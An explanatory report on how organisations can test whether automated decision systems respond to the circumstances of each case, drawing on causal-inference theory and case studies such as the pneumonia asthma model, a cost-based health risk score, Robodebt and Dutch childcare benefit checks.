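# Can organisations verify that an automated decision system understands context?

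## What context is and what it would mean to understand it

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a case, or largely settles it. Some follow fixed rules, some use a statistical model trained on past cases, and some use a language model. Banks use them to decide on loans, public agencies to assess benefit claims, hospitals to help with diagnosis and treatment, and businesses to run daily operations. The system works from a record, which is the data it receives about the case. The record doesn't contain everything that makes a decision right, so an organisation that uses such a system needs some way to tell whether the system's decisions respond to the circumstances of each case or only to patterns in past data.

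Suppose two people with mortgages ask the same lender for payment relief. Their records are identical, and the entry that matters most is an income that fell by half three months ago. One is on parental leave and has a date for returning to work. The other worked for a company that has closed. Lower payments for a few months would help the parent manage until then. The same offer could just postpone the other borrower's trouble and add to the debt, because nobody knows when that income will recover or to what level.

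Mortgage rules already distinguish between these cases. Fannie Mae, the American company that buys home loans from lenders, requires the firms that collect payments to consider a repayment plan when a temporary hardship caused the arrears and no longer appears to be a problem. For a permanent or long-term hardship, it provides for a loan modification, which adds the overdue amounts to the balance and extends the term to 40 years. If a borrower's employer has just closed, the hardship may or may not be long-term, so deciding still takes some judgement even with all the facts.

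Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders, states the duty more broadly. Under its *MCOB 13.3 Dealing fairly with customers*, a mortgage lender must consider which kinds of relief are appropriate "given the individual circumstances of the customer". The chapter is a fair guide to what context covers. Context is the facts about a case, the purpose of the rule and the effects of the decision, so far as they bear on the right decision, whether or not they are in the record. The facts include what the FCA calls the "root cause of the payment shortfall". The purpose is to deal fairly with people in difficulty and to keep repossession as a last resort. The effects include what an arrangement will do to the borrower's overall balance, which the lender must take into account.

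Context in this sense has no natural limit. For consumer credit, the FCA limits it to circumstances of which the firm "is or should be aware". Some lenders objected that they have little information about people in the early stages of difficulty, and in *Strengthening protections for borrowers in financial difficulty* (2024) the FCA accepted that finding everyone at risk is neither possible nor proportionate. But a firm is often aware of more than its software receives. For instance, British mortgage lenders must keep recordings of phone calls about arrears. A borrower may have explained the closure in one of those calls, so the lender has the explanation on file while the decision system has only the income figure.

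### Three failures and their remedies

A lender that gives both borrowers the same answer has probably made a mistake with one of them, and this can happen in three ways. The relevant fact may never have reached the system, it may have reached the system without affecting the decision, or it may have affected the decision in the wrong way. For example, the system might treat the date a borrower returned to work as the date their income stopped.

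When the fact is missing from the record, no improvement to the system helps. The two borrowers have the same record, so any system that decides from the record alone will give them the same decision or, if it has some randomness, the same odds of each decision. If 70 of every 100 borrowers with this record are on leave and 30 have lost their jobs, and both kinds of error count equally, the best any system can do is treat all 100 as if they were on leave and get 30 wrong. Doing better requires a new fact, which could come from a question on the form, a phone call, or a link to the file where somebody already wrote the answer down.

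If a system ignores a fact it already has, the organisation has to retrain it or give it different instructions, because more data will not help. If the system uses the fact wrongly, the organisation has to correct the rule or inference that connects the fact to the decision.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes part of this separation precise for language models that answer questions from documents. A question and a set of facts have sufficient context if and only if some plausible answer to the question exists given those facts. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it can be used on live cases. The larger models of 2024 answered well when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it was not. Smaller models often made mistakes even with sufficient context. Leading models also answered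 correctly in 35 to 62% of the cases with insufficient context, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the context contained the relevant fact. A lender could apply the same test to its own records. For the two borrowers, the record does not contain enough information to choose between forms of relief, so the lender should ask them.

The mix of failures varies widely between systems. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a small language model that looks facts up in an external store. Of its 45 errors on a set of factual questions, 12 came from never looking up the right thing and 32 from lookups that did not return the answer. In the remaining case, the model had the answer but failed to state it. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examines 2,588 failures by four small models that had a passage containing the answer. The most common failure, at 61 to 100% depending on the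 model, was producing text with no meaningful overlap with the passage. These models are much weaker than those organisations would now choose for serious decisions, and the percentages will not carry over. But an organisation that knew only the error rates could not have told that the first model needed better lookups and the others did not.

Finding out which failure occurred can be hard even with a full log. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that take a series of actions with software tools. Their catalogue of agent failures includes close counterparts to all three: Insufficient Context, Context Miss and Wrong Context, though the last covers reliance on irrelevant or misleading material rather than misuse of a good fact. When they asked models to diagnose failures from the logs unaided, the best, GPT-5.1, was 18% accurate.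 Their own method, which first turns the log into a structured graph of steps, was 28 to 54% accurate on runs where they had planted known errors.

### Rules, statistical models and language models

The kind of failure to expect depends partly on the kind of system. A fixed rule uses the fields its author thought of. For example, the rule "If income has fallen by 40% or more, defer three payments" leaves out the reason for the fall, and anyone who reads the rule can see that.

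A statistical model learns from past cases how to get from fields to decisions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) denotes the learned function from inputs to outputs by *f*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for the parameters that the model adjusts to fit a set of examples. The model still cannot use a fact directly if no field records it, but another field may stand in for that fact. This is how shortcuts arise. A shortcut is a feature that goes with the right answer in past data but is not what makes it right. If most past borrowers of about thirty with a halved income were on parental leave, a model could learn to treat that age as a sign that the loss of income is temporary. It would do well until a firm with a young workforce shut down, when it would treat those workers' loss of income as temporary too.

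*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an experiment that revealed a shortcut of this kind. Researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It sorted them reliably, but it was relying on actors' names, which happened to go with good or bad reviews in the training data. Swapping in an actor with the opposite association often changed the model's classification.

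Language models can take in free text, so the borrower's letter or a note of the phone call can go straight into the record. This removes much of the first problem, the missing fact. But a sentence about the closed factory may still count for less than the tone of the letter, and nobody can look up how the model weighs the two as they could with a written rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, because these models spread information across billions or trillions of parameters.

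Secrecy is a more ordinary source of opacity than complexity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses the distinction between models that are too complex for anyone to follow and models that their owners keep secret. A tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending is secret but, according to its documentation, not especially complex. A contract or a court order can end secrecy, but it can't make a complex model easier to follow.

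### The dispute over the word "understand"

People disagree about whether the word "understand" should be applied to such systems at all, and Queloz and Beckmann sort them into three camps. One camp, the "anthropomorphisers", uses the word freely. According to Freeborn, their main argument is that some degree of understanding best explains why these systems can do tasks they weren't trained to do.

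"Deflationists" hold that automated systems only do statistics. Bishop defends a strong version of this view in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020). He accepts that causal reasoning will help with particular engineering tasks, but argues that it brings AI no closer to meaning or human understanding. A view like this gives the same answer for every system, good or bad, so it is of limited help to a lender choosing between two of them.

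"Indifferentists" think the question is pointless as long as the outputs are right. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, took this view in a podcast interview, *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025). He said that if a model gives the right answer every time, he does not much care whether it reasoned its way there or used a lookup table.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that neither deflationists nor indifferentists can avoid the concept. They imagine a doctor who has asked an AI model about a puzzling patient, received an intriguing diagnosis, and must decide whether to trust it.

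She might start by describing the model mathematically. It turns text into numbers, passes them through layers of calculation and returns probabilities for the next piece of text. This description is equally correct when the diagnosis is ludicrous, so it doesn't help her. She might instead say that the model matches patterns. But then she has to distinguish matching based on how a disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are related from matching based on which words tend to occur together, which is again the distinction between understanding and parroting.

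Two models can both score 95% on a test of medical diagnosis, one of them largely through shortcuts, so she cannot tell from such a track record whether her model relies on them. Looking only at its results for patients like this one would not solve the problem, because which patients are alike depends on the disease, and she consulted the model because she did not know what the disease was. The lender has a similar problem. The relevant comparison might be everyone whose income halved, or only those whose employer closed, and the lender cannot tell which from the track record.

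The doctor therefore needs to know something about the model that holds for the new case as well as the old ones. She can ask whether its answers would change if the causes of the illness were different, whether they stay the same when inessential details of the case change, whether they fit with its answers to related questions, or whether they come from a general rule rather than a store of examples. Philosophers have proposed each of these as an account of what understanding is, so she is still asking about understanding, even if she calls it something else.

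The argument makes a more convincing case for the distinction than for using the word "understanding". A deflationist could accept every step and still speak of "structure-tracking" statistics. Queloz and Beckmann would answer that the debate was about the distinction, and for an organisation's purposes that seems right.

Most organisations are not in the doctor's predicament, so the indifferentists have a better reply than it suggests. A lender decides thousands of fairly ordinary cases and can count its errors. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* states the general principle that a tool is reliable under a specified range of conditions if it gives the right outputs consistently enough, and that nobody has to know its inner workings to establish this. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* discusses this view, reliabilism, as an alternative to explanation in medicine. *Beyond Explainable AI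 (XAI)* (2026) adds that people trust one another's judgement with very little idea of how brains produce it. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) points out that people usually want to see inside a model for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, which an organisation can often pursue directly.

Much of this is right and covers a good deal of everyday use, but the words "specified range of conditions" raise a difficulty. Carlini's own example is a language model that played chess well and almost always made legal moves. When he gave it the notation found in old chess books, which names the same squares differently, it produced text that looked like moves but had nothing to do with the position on the board. Carlini did not think this reflected badly on the model, since nobody had trained it on that notation. But a lender has to know in advance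 which changes are like the change of notation, and it cannot learn this from past results within the old range. Someone has to judge which differences between cases matter, and then check how the system handles them.

### A working sense

Both sides therefore need a stated range of cases and a view of which differences count. Under a working definition that builds on these, a system understands context when its decisions change with relevant circumstances, stay the same when irrelevant ones change, and rest on a basis that will hold in new cases within a stated scope. The scope is the range of cases and conditions that the claim of understanding covers.

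A system that receives the borrower's letter should propose different relief if the letter reports a closed employer instead of parental leave, but not if the sender has a different surname or the same facts appear in a different order. Queloz and Beckmann recommend checks of this sort where nobody can inspect the model's mechanisms, though they regard the results as hints, not conclusive evidence. The requirement of a lasting basis is the hardest to verify, since a system could pass every check anyone thought of by using shortcuts that happen to hold. This requirement also makes causal models relevant, which describe what would happen if something were different.

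Whether the system is conscious has no bearing on which borrower needs a deferral, and a conscious loan officer who never opens the letter also fails the test. How often people do better is a question for experiment. Freeborn takes a similar line, using a deliberately "thin" notion of understanding that is not modelled on humans. On this account, a system understands a property of a target when it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stays reliably connected to the target and supports good predictions. Understanding comes in degrees, from memorising to a compact grasp of how things depend on one another. Freeborn does not claim to capture the everyday meaning of the word, and leaves language models for separate treatment. Someone who reserves "understanding" for conscious beings can accept the same tests under another name.

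Verifying that a system understands context means gathering evidence strong enough for a stated use, which is less than proof. A lender needs much weaker evidence for a system that only sorts requests into queues for staff to read than for one that turns borrowers down.

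## What theory says behaviour can prove

Most organisations already have evidence of how well a decision system predicts what happened in past cases. A lender can hold some old cases back from training, run the system on them and count the errors. But to choose between forms of relief, the lender needs to know what will happen if it does something it did not do in those cases.

### Two worlds with the same data

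Suppose 30% of a lender's borrowers have a drop in income during the year. Of these, 40% miss payments, compared with 10% of the rest, so 19% miss payments overall (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10%). The lender is considering a scheme that would make up the lost income, and wants to know how many missed payments it would prevent.

In one possible world, the drop in income causes the extra missed payments. Once the scheme makes up the income, these borrowers pay as reliably as everyone else, and the overall rate falls from 19% to 10%. In another, an illness that appears nowhere in the lender's files causes both the drop in income and the extra missed payments. Everyone whose income drops is ill, and ill borrowers miss payments because they are in hospital or can't deal with their post, whatever their income, so making up the income leaves the rate at 19%.

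The lender's data are identical in both, so a system that puts the risk at 40% for borrowers with a drop and 10% for the others is exactly right either way. A million more cases would only confirm the same percentages. The system can therefore estimate the risk of a missed payment accurately without any understanding of what would prevent one.

Observing a factor is different from intervening on it, which means deliberately changing it. P(missed | no drop) is the rate of missed payments among borrowers who happen to have had no drop, and it is 10% in both worlds. P(missed | do(no drop)) is the rate after someone has made sure that nobody has a drop, and it is 10% in one world and 19% in the other. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the *do* notation, gives the example of a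 shop that doubles a price. The shop cannot predict the result from sales data alone, because customers would react to the change.

Observation can even make a harmful treatment look helpful. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical population in which doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. Only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure, and most of them would survive without the drug. The drug improves their chances, but nobody without the resistance survives after taking it. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if everyone were given the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it.

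The same work proves a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, about three layers of questions called seeing, doing and imagining. For the lender, seeing covers how often borrowers with an income drop miss payments. Doing covers how many would miss them if the lender replaced the lost income. Imagining covers whether a particular borrower who missed a payment would have paid if the lender had offered a deferral. The theorem shows that complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions at the next layer open for almost any set of causal mechanisms. "Almost any" means that if someone drew the mechanisms at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero, and between seeing and doing there are no exceptions.

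Past data can still support causal conclusions, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. In the drug example, a hospital might know that doctors prescribe by blood pressure and that nothing else affects both the prescription and survival. It could then calculate the survival rates of treated patients with and without high blood pressure, weight each rate by that blood-pressure group's share of all patients, and get the correct 25%. But the hospital would need to get that knowledge from outside the data.

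How much information is missing depends on the case. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a worst case, a family of systems in which the missing information grows with the square of the number of variables, even with unlimited observational data. The theorem applies most directly to a statistical model trained only on the lender's own past cases. A language model has also been trained on reports of experiments and people's explanations of why borrowers default, so it may have causal information that the lender's files lack, but it may not use that information when assessing a particular case.

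### Many models with the same score

Even when the world is fixed, a good score may not show which of many possible models a system has learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on cases held back from training. This differs from the more familiar problem of shortcuts that improve the score. One skin-cancer model relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, and the marks helped it score well on the data it had. When a procedure is underspecified, a model without the shortcut would score just as well, but nothing in the procedure favours it.

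Their hospital example shows how differently models with similar accuracy can behave. They trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 American patients. They combined three types of network with five random seeds, which are arbitrary numbers that set where training starts. On patients held back from training, all 15 versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main measure of accuracy.

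The researchers then altered the test data by shifting the time of day of every entry and, in a further test, also removing blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Hospitals measure most patients' kidney function in a routine morning panel and order extra tests for patients who worry them, so the timing and choice of tests carry information about the staff as well as the patient. The scores fell and spread out, although kidney function does vary somewhat over the day, so the alteration does not test reliance on hospital routine alone. Of two versions that differed only in their seed, one was far more sensitive to the changes, and most of the decisions that flipped in one version were at different points in patients' stays from those that flipped in the other. In a preliminary check, a version that avoided the time-of-day shortcut by training without any time stamps did just as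 well on held-back patients.

*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that health records can be insufficient to distinguish how a patient's underlying physiology relates to the outcome at a given site from how that site delivers care. More hospital data of the same kind may not resolve this.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in 100 versions of an early language model, BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test, but they varied much more on most tests designed to expose shortcuts. A version's score on one of those tests was usually a poor predictor of its score on another. An organisation should therefore treat a test result as evidence about the exact version it tested. If the supplier retrains the model, even on the same data, the old result may no longer hold.

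### What good decisions under changed conditions reveal

Behaviour under changed conditions can prove much more. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) use "agent" to mean any system that chooses decisions to serve a goal, whether or not it is a language model. They ask what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions after interventions on its environment.

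Regret measures how far a system's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. If the best possible decisions would earn a lender £100 per borrower on average and the system's decisions earn £99, its regret is £1. In symbols, regret is δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | system's policy], where U is the utility, a number for how good the outcome is, and E denotes the average.

Their Theorem 1 covers systems with no regret under any of a large set of interventions. For almost all decision tasks that meet the assumptions below, such a system's decisions are enough to reconstruct the full causal model of everything that influences the outcome. This model includes which factors cause which and how strongly, even for factors the system never observes. Theorem 2 shows that if regret never exceeds δ, the decisions determine an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links. For small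 δ, the errors in the model's probabilities are at most proportional to δ. Theorem 3 shows the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out decisions with low regret.

The reconstruction finds the point at which the system's decision changes. Suppose the lender's system decides only whether to buy cover against a missed payment. Cover costs £20, and a missed payment without cover costs £100, so cover is worth buying when the chance of a missed payment exceeds 20%. A tester then tells the system that a scheme has made up all lost income, and that a bank fault will block a random fraction *r* of payments. If *p* is the rate of missed payments that remains after the scheme, the total rate with the fault is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

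An ideal system starts buying cover when this total reaches 20%. In the world where lost income is the cause, *p* is 10% and the system switches at *r* = 11.1%. In the illness world, *p* is 19% and it switches at *r* = 1.2%. An observer who knows the costs can calculate *p* from the value of *r* at which the system switches, without looking inside it. A system that switches at the right value must contain, in some form, information about which world it is in, and that information could not have come from the lender's past data.

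The estimate of *p* is less precise if the observer knows only that the system's regret is at most £1 per borrower. The switch in the first world could then come anywhere between 10% and 12.2%, which gives an estimate between 8.9% and 11.1%. That range still rules out the illness world. If the limit were £5, the same system could meet it in both worlds, and this test would no longer separate them.

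The full proof repeats this for every factor. It fixes all the others, recovers how the remaining one responds, and counts another factor as a direct cause if changing it alters that response. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because decisions under interventions already contain information about the effects of interventions.

Richens and Everitt rely on several assumptions:

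- The system does well under every "local" intervention, which sets or shifts a factor without regard to the others, and under every random mixture of such interventions.
- Its decision does not change anything that goes on to affect the outcome. Buying cover fits, since it has no effect on whether the borrower pays.
- No single decision is best under all conditions.
- The observer knows the utility, and the list of factors includes every common cause.

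The theorems also assume that the system knows which intervention has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes its task easier, so a system needs at least the same knowledge to cope with changes it isn't told about.

A system can learn a causal model only if its training data and built-in assumptions are enough to determine that model. If a supplier trained a system only on past loans but promises that it will cope with any change in conditions, the lender can ask where the causal information came from.

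### What success at long tasks reveals

Besides changing the conditions, setting longer tasks can make behaviour informative. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that takes a series of actions, each of which moves its environment from one state to another with some probability. The paper defines a world model as a set of estimates of those probabilities. A goal is a sequence of steps that the system must complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible system, so a system with δ = 10% succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one could.

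By their Theorem 1, the decisions of a system with failure rate δ on all goals up to depth *n* determine an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Suppose that deferring payments gets a certain kind of borrower back on track 30% of the time. The system must choose between two goals for 100 such deferrals, either that at most *r* succeed or that more than *r* do, and its first action must commit it to one of them. When *r* is small, the better bet is that more than *r* succeed. An ideal system switches to the other goal as *r* rises past about 30, so the switching point gives an estimate of the success rate.

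With a failure rate of 10%, the bound on the error in that 30% is about 22 percentage points at depth 11 and 7 points at depth 101. For rare outcomes, the bound is larger relative to the probability itself. If the true probability is 1%, the bound at depth 101 is about 1.5 points, so the system could act as if the outcome never happens and still qualify. This matters for context because the circumstance that should change a decision is often rare.

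Theorem 2 in the same paper shows a limit of the method: a system can be optimal for immediate results without containing any world model. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. A lender that sees a system choose the best next step every time therefore cannot infer that the system knows each step's probability of success.

In simulations, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from systems that failed completely at some goals, as long as the systems did well on average. The simulated environments had only 20 states and five actions. The theorem assumes that the system sees the whole state of the environment, that the probabilities never change and that every state can be reached from every other. It shows that the system's decisions contain the information, but not that the system uses it to plan.

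The paper also shows that coping with new conditions takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. If two features of a borrower's situation always change together, a system can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until somebody changes one of them directly. An agent that handles every kind of task in today's lending market may therefore still fail when the market changes.

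Work in 2026 has loosened several of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to systems that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. The version for random behaviour requires a failure rate below one half and has a looser error bound. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires low regret only on average over a set of diagnostic goals, rather than on every goal. That is enough to recover the effects of actions, but working out what would have happened in a past case requires further assumptions.

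*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) raises a difficulty with the whole approach. In the earlier theorems, the system receives a label for its task or conditions, and an observer infers the system's model by changing that label. In this paper, the system gets no label and has to work out its situation from what it has seen so far, so it must hold the information in memory. Organisations are usually in this position, because their software isn't told about changes such as the closure of a local employer. The planner in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) is designed to handle unannounced change. It starts from an explicit causal model and tracks how likely each possible shift is.

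### What an organisation may infer

All these theorems show that if a system does well under enough changes or goals, then it contains a model. An organisation usually wants to establish that the system will do well under untested changes, which the theorems assume.

A lender cannot test every combination of changes. With 20 yes-or-no factors, each of which a tester can set to yes, set to no or leave alone, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, not counting mixtures. A system could pass every test the lender had time for and fail the next one, and any sample of tests also has statistical limits. Richens and Everitt expect that good decisions under a smaller set of changes still imply some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. That seems reasonable, but their theorems do not measure how much knowledge a given set of tests implies.

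Failures are easier to interpret. If the lender knows that income is the cause and the system acts as though fabricating it made no difference, then on this point the system either has the wrong causal model or does not act on the right one. The lender can learn this without testing another 3.5 billion combinations.

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment also excludes much of what organisations care about. Buying cover doesn't affect whether a borrower pays, but deferring payments does. Refusing a loan or starting a treatment also affects the outcome. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such decisions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the outcome through intermediate steps. The results on long tasks also cover actions that change the environment, but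 mostly in environments much simpler than a loan book. The assumption therefore looks like a less fundamental obstacle than it did in 2024, although a lender still can't check most of the assumptions for its own business.

A harder problem is that a system can have an excellent causal model of the wrong things. The 2024 theorems guarantee a model only of factors that influence the utility. Suppose the lender scores its system on payments collected within 90 days. The system might learn which letters, calls and offers bring in money during that time, under every change in conditions. It would not need to learn how the arrangement affects the borrower's balance two years later, though that effect also matters under the FCA's rules. No test of regret would reveal the omission, because regret is calculated from the same 90-day score, so someone has to decide which outcomes count before the tests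 begin.

### Tests the theory favours

Once the error rate is clear, more held-back cases of the same kind add little. The theory favours tests that change something, especially where rival explanations of the system's success predict different responses. To find out whether the lender's system treats lost income as a sign of illness or as a cause in itself, testers should present a borrower whose income fell and whose insurer has since made up the difference. Adding more borrowers with lost income would not help, since both explanations predict the same response to them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies the general problem of how far one has to move from the observed history before models that agree on it make different predictions.

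Testers learn more from graded changes than from a single one. If they raise the share of income that the insurer covers in steps of 10% and note where the decision switches, they learn roughly how much weight the system gives to income. A single altered case would show only whether that weight is enough to change the decision. For an agent that carries out long tasks, a choice between two incompatible goals can serve the same purpose. Success on one kind of test is a poor guide to success on another, so each requirement needs its own test. A lender that wants decisions to ignore the time of day and to respond to the cause of an income drop has to test for both.

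Altering the record shows how the system responds, but the lender also needs to know which response is right, and finding out may require intervening in the world. The lender could offer the income scheme to a random half of the borrowers whose income has dropped. If income is the cause, about 10% of those who get the scheme will miss payments, against 40% of those who don't. If illness is the cause, about 40% of both groups will. The lender then knows what the system should do with the borrower whose insurer has made up the lost income.

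## Cases in which systems followed the record and missed the circumstances

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several American institutions tested whether statistical models could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models estimated each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a fault found before any of the models was used on patients. One method produced readable rules, one of which gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients.

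Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than average because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. The record listed asthma along with age, blood tests and X-ray findings, but not the care that followed. A hospital that sent these patients home because the model rated them as low-risk would have removed the treatment that kept them alive. In *do* notation, the model estimated P(death | asthma), while the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)).

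No patient came to harm, because the researchers read the rule before starting the clinical trial they had planned. The most accurate models in the study were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. On one dataset, the network gave a patient who had died a higher risk than a patient who had survived in 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method with one visible weight per item. The team assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might have rated them as safe to send home. So the team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but where they could fix it by changing a single weight.

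Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 of the patients. It was slightly more accurate on those records than the other methods they compared, so readability did not reduce accuracy here. It also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got care earlier and got more of it.

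Testing accuracy on more past patients would not have exposed the fault, since the asthma patients among them had also been treated in intensive care. A quicker test would have been to give the network the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and show a doctor the two predicted risks. This test works even on a model whose workings nobody can interpret, but it covers only the conditions that someone thinks to vary.

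### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, these tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used tool, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%.

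The software received insurance claims data, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and past costs, but not the patient's race. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, and health systems used the score as a measure of need. But costs leave out care that a sick person never received. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research that suggests likely reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and children, doctors' perceptions of patients, and patients' mistrust.

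As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the threshold for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed, which raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but their choices corrected only a small part of the gap.

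A developer who checked the software against costs would have found nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients' later care cost $5,147 and White patients' cost $4,995, and the figures were also close at the top of the range. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. They could do this because they had access that outsiders seldom get, to the inputs, the scores, the outcome the software was trained to predict and the patients' later health. Hospitals already hold diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could have made the same comparison on past patients before using the software.

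The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then kept the inputs and training process the same but had the model predict a mixture of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

### Robodebt

Australian law bases income support on what a person earned in each fortnight, so that help arrives when they need it. A government scheme known as Robodebt did not follow this rule between 2015 and 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how that happened, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview chapter of its findings. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two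 differed and the person did not explain why, the software divided the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole tax year.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, and then loses the job. For the next 13 fortnights they claim benefits and truthfully declare no income. The software averages the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so it counts A$1,000 of income in each fortnight when the person earned nothing, and A$13,000 appears to be undeclared. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, which simplifies the real rules, the person owes nothing but is charged A$500 for each of those 13 fortnights. That comes to A$6,500, or A$7,150 with a 10% penalty.

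Every figure in this example is accurate, including the annual total, but the tax data don't show when the person earned the money. The department had the person's fortnightly declarations, but the scheme treated the tax data as better evidence. Before Robodebt, a mismatch was only a reason for staff to look into a case. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year and, where necessary, required employers to give more detail. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 possible overpayments, and it left recipients to disprove them. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep them for six months.

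Many people never replied. The department wrote to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. Some first heard about their debt from a debt collector. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

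In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be unlawful, and policy staff warned that the debts might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. From December 2016, newspapers reported many debts that were demonstrably wrong. Members of an appeals tribunal set some debts aside, but the tribunal didn't publish those decisions and the department continued as before. The department stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, after two Federal Court cases and advice from the Solicitor-General that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence.

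The department could have measured the error during the pilots by collecting payslips for a few hundred cases, but it launched the online scheme without properly evaluating the pilots. It could also have checked whether recipients had steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who wrote an expert report for the commission, checked this using the government's own data. Almost nobody had stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Averaging is especially unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains.

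The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. A welfare lawyer could have found Robodebt's flaw by seeing only the line of arithmetic that averaged a person's annual income across fortnights.

### Dutch childcare benefits

Dutch parents receive a childcare allowance in advance, based on an estimate, and must be able to prove later how much care they used and that they paid their own share. The tax office decided both whom to check and what to reclaim, and it used software mainly to choose whom to check.

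Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes the software as a model that scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy. It learned from past applications and used dozens of indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In a letter to parliament, the state secretary for finance explained that the tax office had added the citizenship indicator because of what earlier checks had found (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2020). The Dutch data protection authority judged it discriminatory and unnecessary. Citizenship served as a shortcut for whether an applicant had the right registration or residence permit, although the tax office had a more objective indicator that showed this for foreign applicants.

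The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face checks or other supervision (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022).

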